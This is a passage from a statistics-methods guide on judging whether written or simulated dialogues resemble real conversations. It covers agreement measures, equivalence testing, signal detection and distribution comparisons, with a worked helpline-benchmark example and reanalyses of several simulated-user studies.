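Zec and colleagues conclude that AC1 might always be appropriate. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations that give this some support, since AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. But it also cites a warning that AC1 measures something different and should not simply replace kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the two scores are not comparable, so Landis and Koch's labels do not suit AC1.

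In the helpline example, suppose two counsellors each marked five randomly chosen dialogues as written, without reading any of the 100. They would agree on about 90.5 of them and get an AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than that of the counsellors who read the dialogues.

The low Cohen's kappa reflects an important disagreement. The two counsellors gave ten "written" answers between them, but never for the same dialogue, so their answers give the charity no consistent guidance on which dialogues to rewrite. However, 90 of the 100 dialogues seemed convincing to both counsellors, so the charity can still conclude that most did, despite the low kappa.

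Kappa is also unstable when so few answers are "written". Suppose the counsellors had both said "written" on five of the ten disputed dialogues and split three to two on the rest. Agreement would rise only from 90% to 95%, but kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.64. In the example from Zec and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, so the estimate was almost uninformative.

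The best solution is to publish how many dialogues both judges called real, how many both called written, and how many they split on, so readers can calculate any statistic they prefer. The charity could also include enough unconvincing dialogues in the test to show whether its judges can pick them out consistently.

### Conflict dialogues and simulated patients

*Words Like Knives* (Shen, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) used free-marginal kappa because the workers' answers were lopsided. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, mostly arguments between friends, partners and relatives. Online workers read 120 of them, each with one of two backstories about the relationship, and two workers judged each version. Workers chose "agree" or "strongly agree" when asked if the material was believable in 87.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.68.

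The meaning of the 0.68 agreement score depends on how many possible answers the calculation assumed, which Shen and colleagues do not state. If it assumed two, believable or not, the workers gave the same answer 84% of the time. But workers who independently said "believable" 87.8% of the time would agree about 79% of the time by chance, so a kappa based on their answer rates would be only about 0.25. If the calculation instead treated five points on a scale as separate answers, the workers chose exactly the same point 74% of the time.

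In either case, the high share of "believable" answers is stronger evidence than the kappa. Most workers found the arguments believable, but they may not have agreed on which ones were unbelievable. Shen and colleagues kept only the believable material for their later experiments, a step that relies on judgments of individual dialogues.

The figures in *Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) do not support the paper's claim that the prevalence problem explains a low kappa. The researchers modified a simulated patient to describe symptoms vaguely, as many real patients do. Three physicians read 41 dialogues, each with two possible final replies, one from the original simulator and one from the modified version. Without knowing which simulator had produced each reply, they chose the reply more like a real patient's or called the two comparable.

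The physicians showed almost no agreement beyond chance, as Fleiss' kappa (−0.06) and AC1 (0.06) both correctly indicate. The three pairs of physicians matched on 34%, 42% and 29% of cases, an average of 35%, while people choosing among three answers at random would match on 33%. Won and colleagues say that the raw agreement was substantial and attribute the low kappa partly to skewed answers, but AC1 is supposed to avoid that problem and was also close to zero.

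AC1 rose to 0.48 on a subset of 19 cases. The subset left out 22 cases in which one physician, a specialist in digestive diseases, had called the replies comparable, mostly because the complaints were outside that specialty. Won and colleagues conclude that the physicians disagreed because of limited expertise, not because they had conflicting ideas of realism.

This explanation is plausible, but selecting cases by one judge's answers almost guarantees that the judge will seem to agree more with the others. Agreement rose sharply in the two pairs that included the specialist but barely changed between the other two physicians, from 41.5% to 42.1%. If those 19 cases had been clearer in general, agreement between these two should have improved too.

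Both physicians who judged the subset also strongly favored the new simulator. The specialist preferred it in 18 of the 19 cases, and the second physician in 14. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would have agreed about 70% of the time, and they agreed 68% of the time. The AC1 of 0.48 therefore reflects a shared preference for the new simulator rather than agreement about which cases it handled better. That preference is still useful evidence, as the pooled ranking was in the tutoring study.

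Won and colleagues also report an AC1 of 0.98 from a check on whether the simulated patient contradicted its medical profile. The three annotators found contradictions in only 0.75% of 265 replies. Annotators who marked no contradictions at all would have scored a perfect 1.

### Unanimous agreement in SaFeR-Steer

Some studies report how often every judge gave the same answer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, did this for dialogues in which a user asks a model about an image, sometimes with a harmful aim that emerges over several turns. Language models wrote the dialogues. Three annotators labelled each sampled dialogue according to whether it was a plausible real-world conversation:

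| Set of dialogues | Number sampled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot batch | 100 | 81% |
| Last batch before full production | 100 | 89% |
| First training set | 500 | 91% |
| Second training set | 100 | 93% |
| Benchmark | 100 | 92% |

Hu and colleagues present these figures as a check on whether the dialogues resemble plausible conversations, but their formula counts a dialogue as agreed if all three annotators say it is plausible or if all three say it is not. The 92% in the last row is therefore the share of benchmark dialogues on which the annotators agreed, not the share they judged plausible. If all three annotators had rejected every dialogue, the score would be 100%.

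Hu and colleagues do not report the share of "plausible" answers for the benchmark sample. Based on the published figures, it could be anywhere from 3% to 97%, depending on how many of the 92 unanimous dialogues were judged plausible and how the judges split on the other eight. The share is probably high, since they refined their generation rules along the way.

The rise from 81% to 93% is ambiguous for the same reason. The dialogues may have become more convincing, but the annotators may also have become more familiar with the task or settled on a common standard.

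Unanimity rates also need a correction for chance. If three annotators each labelled 97% of dialogues "plausible" at random, without reading them, they would all agree on about 91% of dialogues. To tell whether the SaFeR-Steer annotators agreed more often than chance would predict, one would need to know how often they said "plausible".

Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of judges grows. If each judge independently says "plausible" 95% of the time, two judges will match on about 90% of dialogues, three on 86% and five on 77%. Unanimity should therefore not be compared between panels of different sizes, or with the average agreement between pairs. Zec and colleagues, for example, list an observed agreement of 0.84 beside an AC1 of 0.88, although a correction for chance cannot raise a score. AC1 is higher here because it is based on pairs of evaluators, who matched about 89%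 of the time, while 0.84 is the share of trials on which all three matched.

If the charity uses three counsellors, it should report how many dialogues got three, two, one and no votes for "plausible". Those four numbers give both how much the counsellors agreed and what share of the dialogues they judged plausible.

### Judges who agree and are wrong

Reliability means that different judges give consistent answers. Reliable answers can still lack validity if the judges share a mistaken belief.

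Some judges in the tutoring study had beliefs of this kind. When the judges explained their answers, 16% thought humans would give longer replies, and 9% thought only a human would admit to not knowing an answer. Both ideas were wrong because the simulated students reused real students' words. If all 30 judges had relied on the second idea, kappa could have been high even though accuracy was poor.

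In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers tried to raise their agreement when rating chatbot replies for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness (the degree to which a human could have produced the reply). Each pair wrote its own guidelines and discussed difficult cases, aiming for an average kappa of 0.7. Two pairs rated the same 50 replies again after each discussion until they reached the target. The other four rated new replies each time, and none reached it.

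Two pairs decided to judge humanlikeness from the reply alone, so a reply that copied a line from the conversation could score high. Two other pairs considered the conversation too and scored copied replies low. Either rule could produce good agreement within a pair, even though the two rules measure different things.

Online workers then rated 400 replies using the six sets of guidelines. For humanlikeness, the sets from the last four pairs gave an average kappa of 0.37 between workers using the same set and 0.22 between workers using different sets. Workers using the best of these sets had a kappa of 0.56 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.24 with workers using the other three. For appropriateness, which all the pairs had understood in much the same way, the averages were much closer, at 0.42 and 0.38.

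The charity could easily make the same mistake. Its counsellors might disagree at first and then adopt a rule that a caller who reveals a suicide plan in the first message must be invented. The rule would make them agree more often, but it would also make them wrong more often if real callers do this. Practice pairs with known answers help prevent this mistake because they can show that a rule is false.

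In a blind mix, the charity knows where each dialogue came from, so it can check whether the judges are right as well as whether they agree. If two judges are each right about 90 of 100 dialogues, they must agree on at least 80. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since two judges can agree on all 100 and be right about only half of them or even none.

Low agreement can be a sign that the written dialogues resemble the logs. If the two cannot be told apart, judges can only guess, so their kappa should be close to zero and their accuracy close to 50% in an evenly divided mix. Requiring a kappa of 0.7 before trusting the judges would therefore rule out the result the counsellors hope for.

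However, careless judges or a confusing question would also produce a kappa near zero. To find out which explanation is right, the charity can add a few obviously artificial dialogues, such as ones where the caller's replies come from unrelated conversations. The tutoring study used its random student this way, and the judges called it human much less often than the others. The charity can also show each counsellor a few dialogues twice. A counsellor who changes many of their answers is probably guessing, while two counsellors who each repeat their answers but disagree with each other are probably using different standards.

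## When failing to tell them apart counts as resemblance

Researchers often conclude that written dialogues resemble real ones because judges' accuracy at telling them apart was "not significantly different from chance". Too few judgments or inattentive judges can produce the same result. To claim resemblance, researchers need evidence that any difference is small, which usually takes far more data than failing to detect a difference.

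Five of the six therapists who answered the AnnoMI survey thought its dialogues reflected real practice. That is 83%, but the figure for all similar therapists could be quite different. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. Wilson's method, which works fairly well for small samples, calculates the interval from the observed share p and the number of answers n:

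(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Five out of six gives a 95% interval (z = 1.96) of about 44% to 97%, so the survey is compatible with nearly all therapists accepting the dialogues or with fewer than half doing so.

Tests of whether judges can spot a simulation have the same problem. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), annotators read recorded practice consultations and ones generated by a language model. They identified the source correctly in 14 of 24 judgments (58%). The 95% confidence interval is 39% to 76%, so they may have been guessing, or they may have been able to identify the source about three-quarters of the time.

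A significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from chance as the one observed if the judges were only guessing. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a significant difference. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that a higher one shows only that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference. Researchers commonly mistake this for evidence that there is no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

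A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. With 64 judgments, judges must get at least 41 right, or 64%, to be significantly better than chance. If their true accuracy is 60%, they will reach 41 only about 30% of the time, so about 70% of such studies would find no significant difference even though one exists.

### PersonaForge's blind study

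Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a study of this size in *PersonaForge*. They built simulated users to train and test AI agents that carry out tasks such as data analysis. A language model plays each user, following a prompt that describes the user's personality, flaws and background. The system starts with a real question that someone asked a chatbot and infers what kind of person might have asked it.

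The blind study had 64 transcripts, 16 from each of four sources. One source was real sessions from users who had agreed to share them, and another was the full PersonaForge system. The other two were weaker versions of the system, one with parts of the prompt removed and one that invented a person first and a question afterwards. The researchers matched the number of user turns, standardised the formatting and shuffled the transcripts. Annotators then labelled each user as real or AI and rated five qualities from 1 to 5, including these two:

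| Source | Judged human | Naturalness | Human-like imperfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sessions | 75% | 4.03 | 3.62 |
| Full system | 72% | 3.88 | 3.59 |
| Parts of prompt removed | 66% | 3.31–3.38 | 3.31–3.38 |
| Person invented first | 62% | 3.31–3.38 | 3.31–3.38 |

Annotators were 51.6% accurate across the real sessions and those from the full system (p = 0.90). They agreed with each other no more than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa = −0.04). Lv and colleagues conclude that annotators cannot reliably distinguish PersonaForge's users from real ones.

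The account of the study does not give the number of annotators, but the results imply two answers per transcript, or 32 for each source. Of these, 24 would have been correct for real sessions (75%) and 9 for simulated ones (28%), which makes 33 of 64 overall (51.6%). Four answers per transcript would give the same percentages, but a p-value of about 0.79. The kappa is also consistent with two answers per transcript if they matched on 19 of the 32 transcripts.

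The annotators were correct in 33 of 64 cases, which gives a 95% interval for accuracy of about 40% to 63%. They may have been guessing, but the study can't rule out that they could spot the simulation fairly often.

The weaker versions show how easy this test was to pass. If each is compared with the real sessions in the same way, accuracy is 55% for the version with parts of the prompt removed and 56% for the one that invented the person first. Neither differs significantly from chance (p ≈ 0.53 and 0.38). By the standard applied to the full system, both weaker versions would also count as indistinguishable from real users.

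Lv and colleagues nevertheless treat the weaker versions' lower scores as evidence that the parts they lack make users seem more real. Those versions received only two and three fewer "human" answers out of 32 than the full system, which received one fewer than the real sessions. The ratings are better evidence for the missing parts, since naturalness dropped by about half a point without them. But the full system also scored 0.03 to 0.25 points below real sessions on all five rated qualities.

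The transcripts were also short, averaging about 6 user turns, while the real multi-turn sessions analysed elsewhere in the paper averaged 26, with a median of 10. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the simulated users stay convincing in longer sessions.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts by assuming a difference large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule it out. Before collecting answers, the researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will treat as negligible. For a margin of 5 percentage points around chance, they need to show that the judges' true accuracy is between 45% and 55%.

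The usual method is two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that true accuracy is 55% or higher, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is 45% or lower. If the researchers can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that accuracy is equivalent to chance within the margin. An easier way to get the same result is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error.

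A statistically significant difference can be small enough to count as negligible. If judges got 53% of 2,000 independent judgments right, they would be significantly better than chance, but the 90% interval, about 51.2% to 54.8%, would fall within a 5-point margin around 50%. A small study can also fail to show either a difference or equivalence. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) labels such comparisons "undetermined" and warns that an interval containing zero difference does not establish equivalence.

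Several studies of simulated people look different when judged this way. The intervals below assume that every judgment was independent, which makes them narrower than they should be if it was not:

| Study | Judgments | Accuracy | 90% interval | Within 10 points of chance? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* | 24 | 58.3% | 42% to 73% | No | No |
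| Lv and colleagues | 64 | 51.6% | 41% to 62% | No | No |
| *SWE-Together* | 312 | 54% | 49% to 59% | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 500, if one per pair | 49.5% | 46% to 53% | Yes | Yes |

The third study, *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated people giving instructions to coding assistants. Four annotators saw a real user's session beside a simulated one and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the simulated session 46% of the time (95% interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Wu and colleagues conclude that the two are generally indistinguishable because the interval includes 50%. But the same interval means that annotators could have been right nearly 60% of the time.

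Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference. *TextSeal* (2026) tested whether a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-generated text, affected which text people preferred. With a 5-point margin, the test established equivalence in four languages but not in Arabic, where the interval reached 5.2 points. Arabic readers may not have noticed the watermark either, but the study could not rule out a difference of 5 points.

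### Choosing a margin

The choice of margin can decide the result. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as maths tutors, compared success rates under six conditions, with 530 dialogues in each. Only 3 of the 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent within 5 points, but all 15 were equivalent within 10. Researchers who chose the margin after seeing these results could decide whether the other 12 pairs counted as equivalent.

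The helpline charity could choose its margin by considering how many obviously artificial dialogues it can tolerate. Suppose judges always recognise the written dialogue in one pair out of ten and guess on the rest. They would be right about that 10% and half of the other 90%, so their accuracy would be 55%. If two pairs in ten were obvious, accuracy would be 60%. With a 10-point margin, the charity could therefore accept a benchmark in which nearly a fifth of the dialogues are easy to recognise. This may be acceptable for comparing two versions of the chatbot, but probably not if the obvious dialogues all involve callers at risk.

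Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical or theoretical reason for a margin should set it to the smallest difference they have the resources to test reliably. That rule would work poorly here because it gives smaller studies wider margins. With 64 judgments and 80% power, the margin would be about 18 points, so judges who were right 68% of the time would count as nearly guessing.

### How many judgments a test needs

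The sample size depends on the margin and the desired power. For judges who are truly guessing, the approximate number of independent judgments is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate for each test, and the 1.282 gives 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct. Lakens gives a similar formula for comparing two averages.

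If the dialogues are indistinguishable, a margin of 5 points requires about 857 judgments, and a margin of 10 points requires about 215. If judges' true accuracy is 52%, very slightly better than chance, a 5-point margin requires about 1,700 judgments because their accuracy is closer to the 55% limit.

A study with fewer than about 270 judgments can't establish equivalence within 5 points, because even if exactly half the answers were correct, the 90% interval would extend below 45% and above 55%. The PersonaForge study's 64 judgments were therefore too few, and the researchers could have calculated this before recruiting anyone.

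About 620 judgments would be enough if the charity only needed to rule out accuracy of 55% or higher. But accuracy well below 50% is also evidence of a difference, so the charity should test a lower limit too.

### Judgments that are not independent

The formulas treat every answer as separate evidence, but several judges often read the same dialogue. Suppose five counsellors each compare the same 40 pairs, giving 200 judgments. If the caller in one written dialogue mentions a service that closed years ago, all five counsellors may recognise that dialogue as written, but the charity learns about only one bad dialogue from their five correct answers.

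If the counsellors' answers on each pair were always either all right or all wrong, 200 judgments would be only as informative as 40 independent ones. The 95% interval for an accuracy of 50% would then be 35% to 65%, instead of 43% to 57%. Real judgments usually fall between this extreme and full independence. A common approximation divides the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per pair and r is the correlation between their correctness. With five judgments per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 judgments are equivalent to about 111 independent ones.

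For a 10-point margin, the charity would then need about 387 judgments instead of 215, which it could get by having five counsellors judge each of 78 pairs. Adding pairs helps more than adding counsellors to the same pairs, because a sixth counsellor is likely to notice many of the same things as the first five.

The same problem affects *SWE-Together*. Its 312 judgments cover 156 pairs, but those pairs come from only 52 tasks, each replayed with three coding models. One real user who wrote in an unusually recognisable way could affect about six judgments.

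Answers from the same judge are also correlated. A counsellor who knows how callers type may be right about most dialogues, while another may apply the same mistaken idea to every one. If two people judge 1,000 dialogues, the study can estimate their accuracy very precisely, but it provides little evidence of what a third person would notice.

Researchers can account for this by resampling whole groups. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether people or AI had written texts. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers grouped the texts by source and resampled whole groups rather than individual texts. The charity could do the same with its pairs, keeping all five judgments of each pair together. It could also resample the counsellors, although this works poorly with only a few of them.

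### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy in a blind mix combines a judge's ability to tell the dialogues apart with the judge's tendency to favour one answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of real dialogues that a judge calls real, and F the share of written dialogues that the judge calls real. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

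d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity and is zero when a judge calls written dialogues "real" as often as real ones. The second, c, measures bias and is negative when a judge leans towards "real".

Suppose two counsellors each judge 100 logs and 100 written dialogues:

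| | Logs called real | Written dialogues called real | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First counsellor | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second counsellor | 98 | 84 | 57% | About 1.0 | About −1.5 |

Two counsellors can be about equally good at telling the dialogues apart even if one of them says "real" unless a dialogue is very suspicious. If half the dialogues were real, a counsellor who called every dialogue real would score exactly 50%, however obvious the written ones were. If all the judges did this, an equivalence test on accuracy would pass with enough judgments, but it wouldn't show that the written dialogues resemble real ones.

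In the PersonaForge study, annotators judged 75% of real sessions and 72% of the full system's sessions to be human. Their d′ is 0.67 − 0.58, or about 0.1. An unbiased judge with this sensitivity would be right about 52% of the time. The estimate is very uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.6 to 0.8. At the upper end, an unbiased judge would be right about 65% of the time.

The annotators were also strongly biased towards answering "human", with a c of about −0.6. Across all four sources, they gave this answer 69% of the time, although only a quarter of the transcripts were real. Telling judges roughly how many dialogues are real, or using a forced choice, could reduce this bias.

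In the virtual-patient study by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, the same formulas give a d′ of about 0.3 for students without a hint and 1.1 for those with one.

The formulas fail when a judge calls every log real, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could identify AI teammates, solves this by adding 0.5 to the count of each kind of answer and 1 to the total. A counsellor who called all 20 logs real would then have a rate of 20.5/21, about 98%.

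### Judges who miss differences

Even a precise d′ estimate of zero shows only that these judges could not tell the dialogues apart. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two explanations. The texts may contain no information about their source, or they may contain information that the judges fail to use.

To separate these, Zhao and colleagues had people and GPT models answer questions about short stories involving things like irony and deception. More than 3,800 people then each saw a human answer and a model's answer about the same story and tried to tell which was which. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to tell the answers apart using features such as length, typos and punctuation.

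For answers by GPT-5, the statistical model was right about 93% of the time. People asked to pick the human answer had a d′ of only 0.27, which corresponds to roughly 55% to 58% accuracy. The answers contained clues that made them easy to separate, but people mostly missed or misused them.

People did better when they had to pick the AI answer instead, with a d′ of 0.77. Because every pair contained one of each, the two tasks required the same decision. The charity could therefore try both "Which caller is real?" and "Which caller did a counsellor write?" in a pilot and use whichever makes judges more accurate.

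Careless judges hide differences too. If half the judges guess and the others are right 60% of the time, overall accuracy is 55%. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) screened for careless judges by including one conversation that was obviously from a bot. It excluded 4 of its 20 annotators because they failed to label that conversation as a bot or did not finish the study. A single check like this is fairly weak, because someone choosing randomly between "human" and "bot" would pass half the time.

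One way to check such a test is to include an imitation known to be poor, like the random student in the tutoring study. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was human. Some games used ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. People mistook it for the human in only 23% of those games, so they could usually recognise a poor imitation.

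*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) shows why equivalence tests also need a check like this. The paper reanalyses GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments. GPT-4's prediction was equivalent to the human result in 58 cases, but a dummy that always predicted no effect passed in 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. Many of the human effects were so small that predicting no effect was close enough to pass.

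The charity should therefore also run the equivalence test on its obviously artificial dialogues, with the same margin and number of judgments. If the artificial dialogues pass too, a pass for the counsellors' dialogues is very little evidence that they resemble real conversations.

### When accuracy is well below 50%

Judges who are wrong much more often than chance must be responding to a real difference. In the study by Jones and Bergen, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had instructions to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, so their accuracy was 27%. If GPT-4.5 had chatted exactly like the human participants, the judges would have chosen it about half the time.

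In a test of whether a machine can pass as human, 27% accuracy by judges is a success, but in a benchmark it means that the dialogues differ from real ones. A test that checks only whether judges do better than chance would miss this difference.

When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, it clearly misread one clue, the length of the answers. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than the human ones, and when asked to pick the AI answer, it correctly tended to choose the longer one. But it also tended to choose the longer one when asked to pick the human answer, so it consistently used a real difference in the wrong direction and scored a d′ of −1.11.

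Above-chance accuracy on one group can also cancel out below-chance accuracy on another. Suppose the helpline's judges correctly identify 65% of the written callers at risk, because those callers disclose their plans too neatly, but only 35% of the other written callers, because those make more typing errors than real callers do. If the two groups are the same size, overall accuracy is 50%, even though both groups differ from the logs. The charity should therefore test the groups separately, with enough judgments for each to pass or fail by itself.

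## Comparing whole collections of dialogues

A benchmark can misrepresent real use even if every dialogue in it would convince a judge. Half of the helpline's 200 benchmark dialogues concern a crisis, in which the caller is at risk, compared with 2% of its logs. Suppose the chatbot handles 60% of crises correctly and 95% of all other conversations. It would score 77.5% on the benchmark, but its success rate in real use would be 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 95%, or 94.3%. Someone reading the dialogues one at a time would not notice the problem, because each dialogue is realistic and only the proportion of crises is wrong.

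To find faults like this, the charity has to compare the whole set of dialogues with a set of real conversations. Most published comparisons of this kind test simulated users, but the same methods work on dialogues that counsellors wrote.

### Correcting the mix

If the benchmark differs from the logs only in its mix of dialogue types, the charity can correct the score by reweighting. It weights each dialogue by its type's share of the logs divided by that type's share of the benchmark. A crisis dialogue counts as 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04 of a dialogue and any other counts as 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96, which brings the score to 94.3%.

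The charity needs only a rough estimate of the real shares. If staff read 500 random logs and find 10 crises, the 95% interval for the share of crises is about 1.1% to 3.6%. The corrected score would then be between 93.7% and 94.6%.

The corrected score is a poor guide to safety, though. If a new version of the chatbot handled 90% of crises instead of 60%, the score would rise by only 0.6 points. The charity should therefore publish the success rate for crises separately.

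Reweighting fails when a type of conversation is missing from the benchmark, because there are no examples to give more weight to. Suppose 10% of real callers are worried about a friend, and the counsellors wrote no such dialogues. If the chatbot succeeds in 94.3% of the other conversations, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 84.9% to 94.9%, depending on how often it succeeds with callers who are worried about a friend.

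Reweighting also cannot correct for written crisis conversations that are easier than real ones, so the charity has to compare what happens within each type of conversation as well as how common each type is.

### Comparing distributions

The most direct method is to choose some features, measure them in both sets and compare the results. For features that sort conversations into categories, such as what the caller wants or which emotion they express, a common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' shares in each category. Suppose 60% of the real conversations are about loneliness, 38% about practical problems and 2% about crises, while the shares for the benchmark dialogues are 30%, 20% and 50%. The differences are 30, 18 and 48 points, so the distance is 48 points, which means that 48% of the benchmark dialogues would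 have to change category to match the real conversations.

Averages can be misleading for numbers such as message counts. If every written dialogue has 8 messages, while half of the logs have 2 and half have 14, both sets average 8. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one set would have to move, on average, to match the other. Here it is 6, because each written dialogue would have to gain or lose 6 messages.

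Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, built realsim, a framework for such comparisons. They took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs. The conversations cover 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to mental health, and the user spends at least four turns on one task in each conversation. A language model summarised each task in a short scenario, such as creating a résumé for an accounts assistant. A simulated user then tried to complete the same task with a chatbot, so the real and simulated sets contained the same mix of tasks.

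The framework compares eight dimensions:

- what the user is trying to do at each turn (intent)
- how the user reacts to the chatbot's replies (feedback)
- the emotions the user expresses
- the personal details the user reveals (identity)
- what the user seems to know about the subject
- the length of the conversation and its messages
- readability and range of vocabulary
- mistakes in grammar and spelling

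Liu and colleagues tested UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages from WildChat, and three general-purpose models. Each general-purpose model played either "a human user" or a persona written to fit the scenario, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. In the last four columns, 0 means that the simulated users match the real ones:

| Source of the user's messages | Words per conversation | Intent gap | Feedback gap | Emotion gap | Identity gap |
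|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored persona | 524 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 5.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 57.9 |
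| Gemma 3, tailored persona | 412 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 89.0 |

The general-purpose models wrote far more than real users, praised the chatbot more and revealed more about their supposed relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues warn that such cooperative users could make a chatbot look better than it is.

Tailored personas widened the identity gap for all three models, apparently because a model given more background includes more of it in the conversation. Counsellors who write from a detailed case description could easily do the same.

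A simulator can also be close to real users on one dimension and far off on another. GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona had the smallest emotion gap in the table and the largest identity gap. Its conversations averaged 7.01 user turns, the same as real ones, but the Wasserstein distance was 1.23 turns because the lengths were spread differently. Even that figure understates the difference, because the researchers made the simulators continue for at least four turns and stopped them after ten.

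UserLM was closest overall, but it had two advantages. Its training data came from one of the two collections in the reference set, and the researchers rejected any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. It also did not reproduce differences between subjects, such as real users expressing sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when inventing brand names.

This method can only find differences in features that someone chose to measure, and the measurements contain errors. Liu and colleagues used a language model to label intent, feedback and personal details. Emotion is especially hard to label from text. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) asked clothes shoppers how satisfied they had felt at each turn. A language model's ratings of the transcripts correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own answers (about 0.17), and other people's ratings did no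 better (0.16). A matching emotion distribution therefore means that the users seem equally upset to an observer, which may be enough for a chatbot that sees only text.

### Comparing replies to the same message

Another design gives the simulated user the opening of a real conversation and compares its next message with what the real person typed. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to WildChat, showing each model a person's first message and the chatbot's answer. The model then had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would have left.

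The researchers first tried 46 prompts with nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,000 English conversations, which produced 828,000 replies. They then used the best prompts and three of the models to build a set of 100,000 paired dialogues. They compared the real and simulated messages on 21 measures, including length, parts of speech, meaning and politeness. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the real and simulated values across conversations. A high correlation for length, for example, means the model wrote longer messages in the conversations where the real person did.

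The correlations were low for every model, and the choice of model made little difference. Twelve of the researchers also tried the task, writing or ending 1,273 turns, and did little better. Their messages were closer to the real ones in grammar, but about as far off as the models' in vocabulary, meaning and style. This suggests that people are not naturally good at writing as a stranger would, although these writers were researchers and not experts in the subjects discussed. It also shows that the task is very hard. Two real people in the same position may type quite different things, so a poor match on one message does not make that message unrealistic.

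The models differed most clearly from real people in when they ended a conversation. In the sample of 2,000, 62% of people left after the chatbot's first answer, while the models continued 87% to 99% of the time. A judge shown one of these follow-up messages would probably find it reasonable, because many people ask a second question. The models' F1 scores for predicting an ending ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect. The human writers scored 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.55 expected from tossing a coin.

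Correlations and distributions reveal different faults. If a model always wrote exactly twice as much as the real person, its message lengths would correlate perfectly with the real ones but have the wrong distribution. Shuffling the real messages among conversations would preserve the distribution but bring the correlation close to zero.

An earlier version of *Real or Robotic?* (2024) used the 100,000 pairs to find out when models simulate people well. The simulations were closest to the real person when that person's first message was long and polite, with few typing errors, which is how the models themselves tend to write. They were also closer for stories than for technical subjects such as programming. The models were therefore reproducing a narrow range of people. A benchmark written by a few counsellors could have the same weakness if its callers, though convincing, all express themselves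 much as a counsellor would.

### Comparing text embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers, produced by a language model, that represents the meaning of a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is a point in space, the logs and the written dialogues form two clouds of points. Researchers can measure how much the clouds overlap without deciding in advance which subjects to count.

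Vowels and colleagues used this method to compare K-Bench's simulated patients with 50 real voice conversations. They cut the real users' 1,151 turns into chunks of about 20 words, so that differences in message length would not affect the result. This gave 1,658 chunks, which they converted into embeddings. They did the same for the simulated patients and calculated three distances, each of which is lower when the sets are more alike:

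| Measure | What it compares | Result for four patient models |
|---|---|---|
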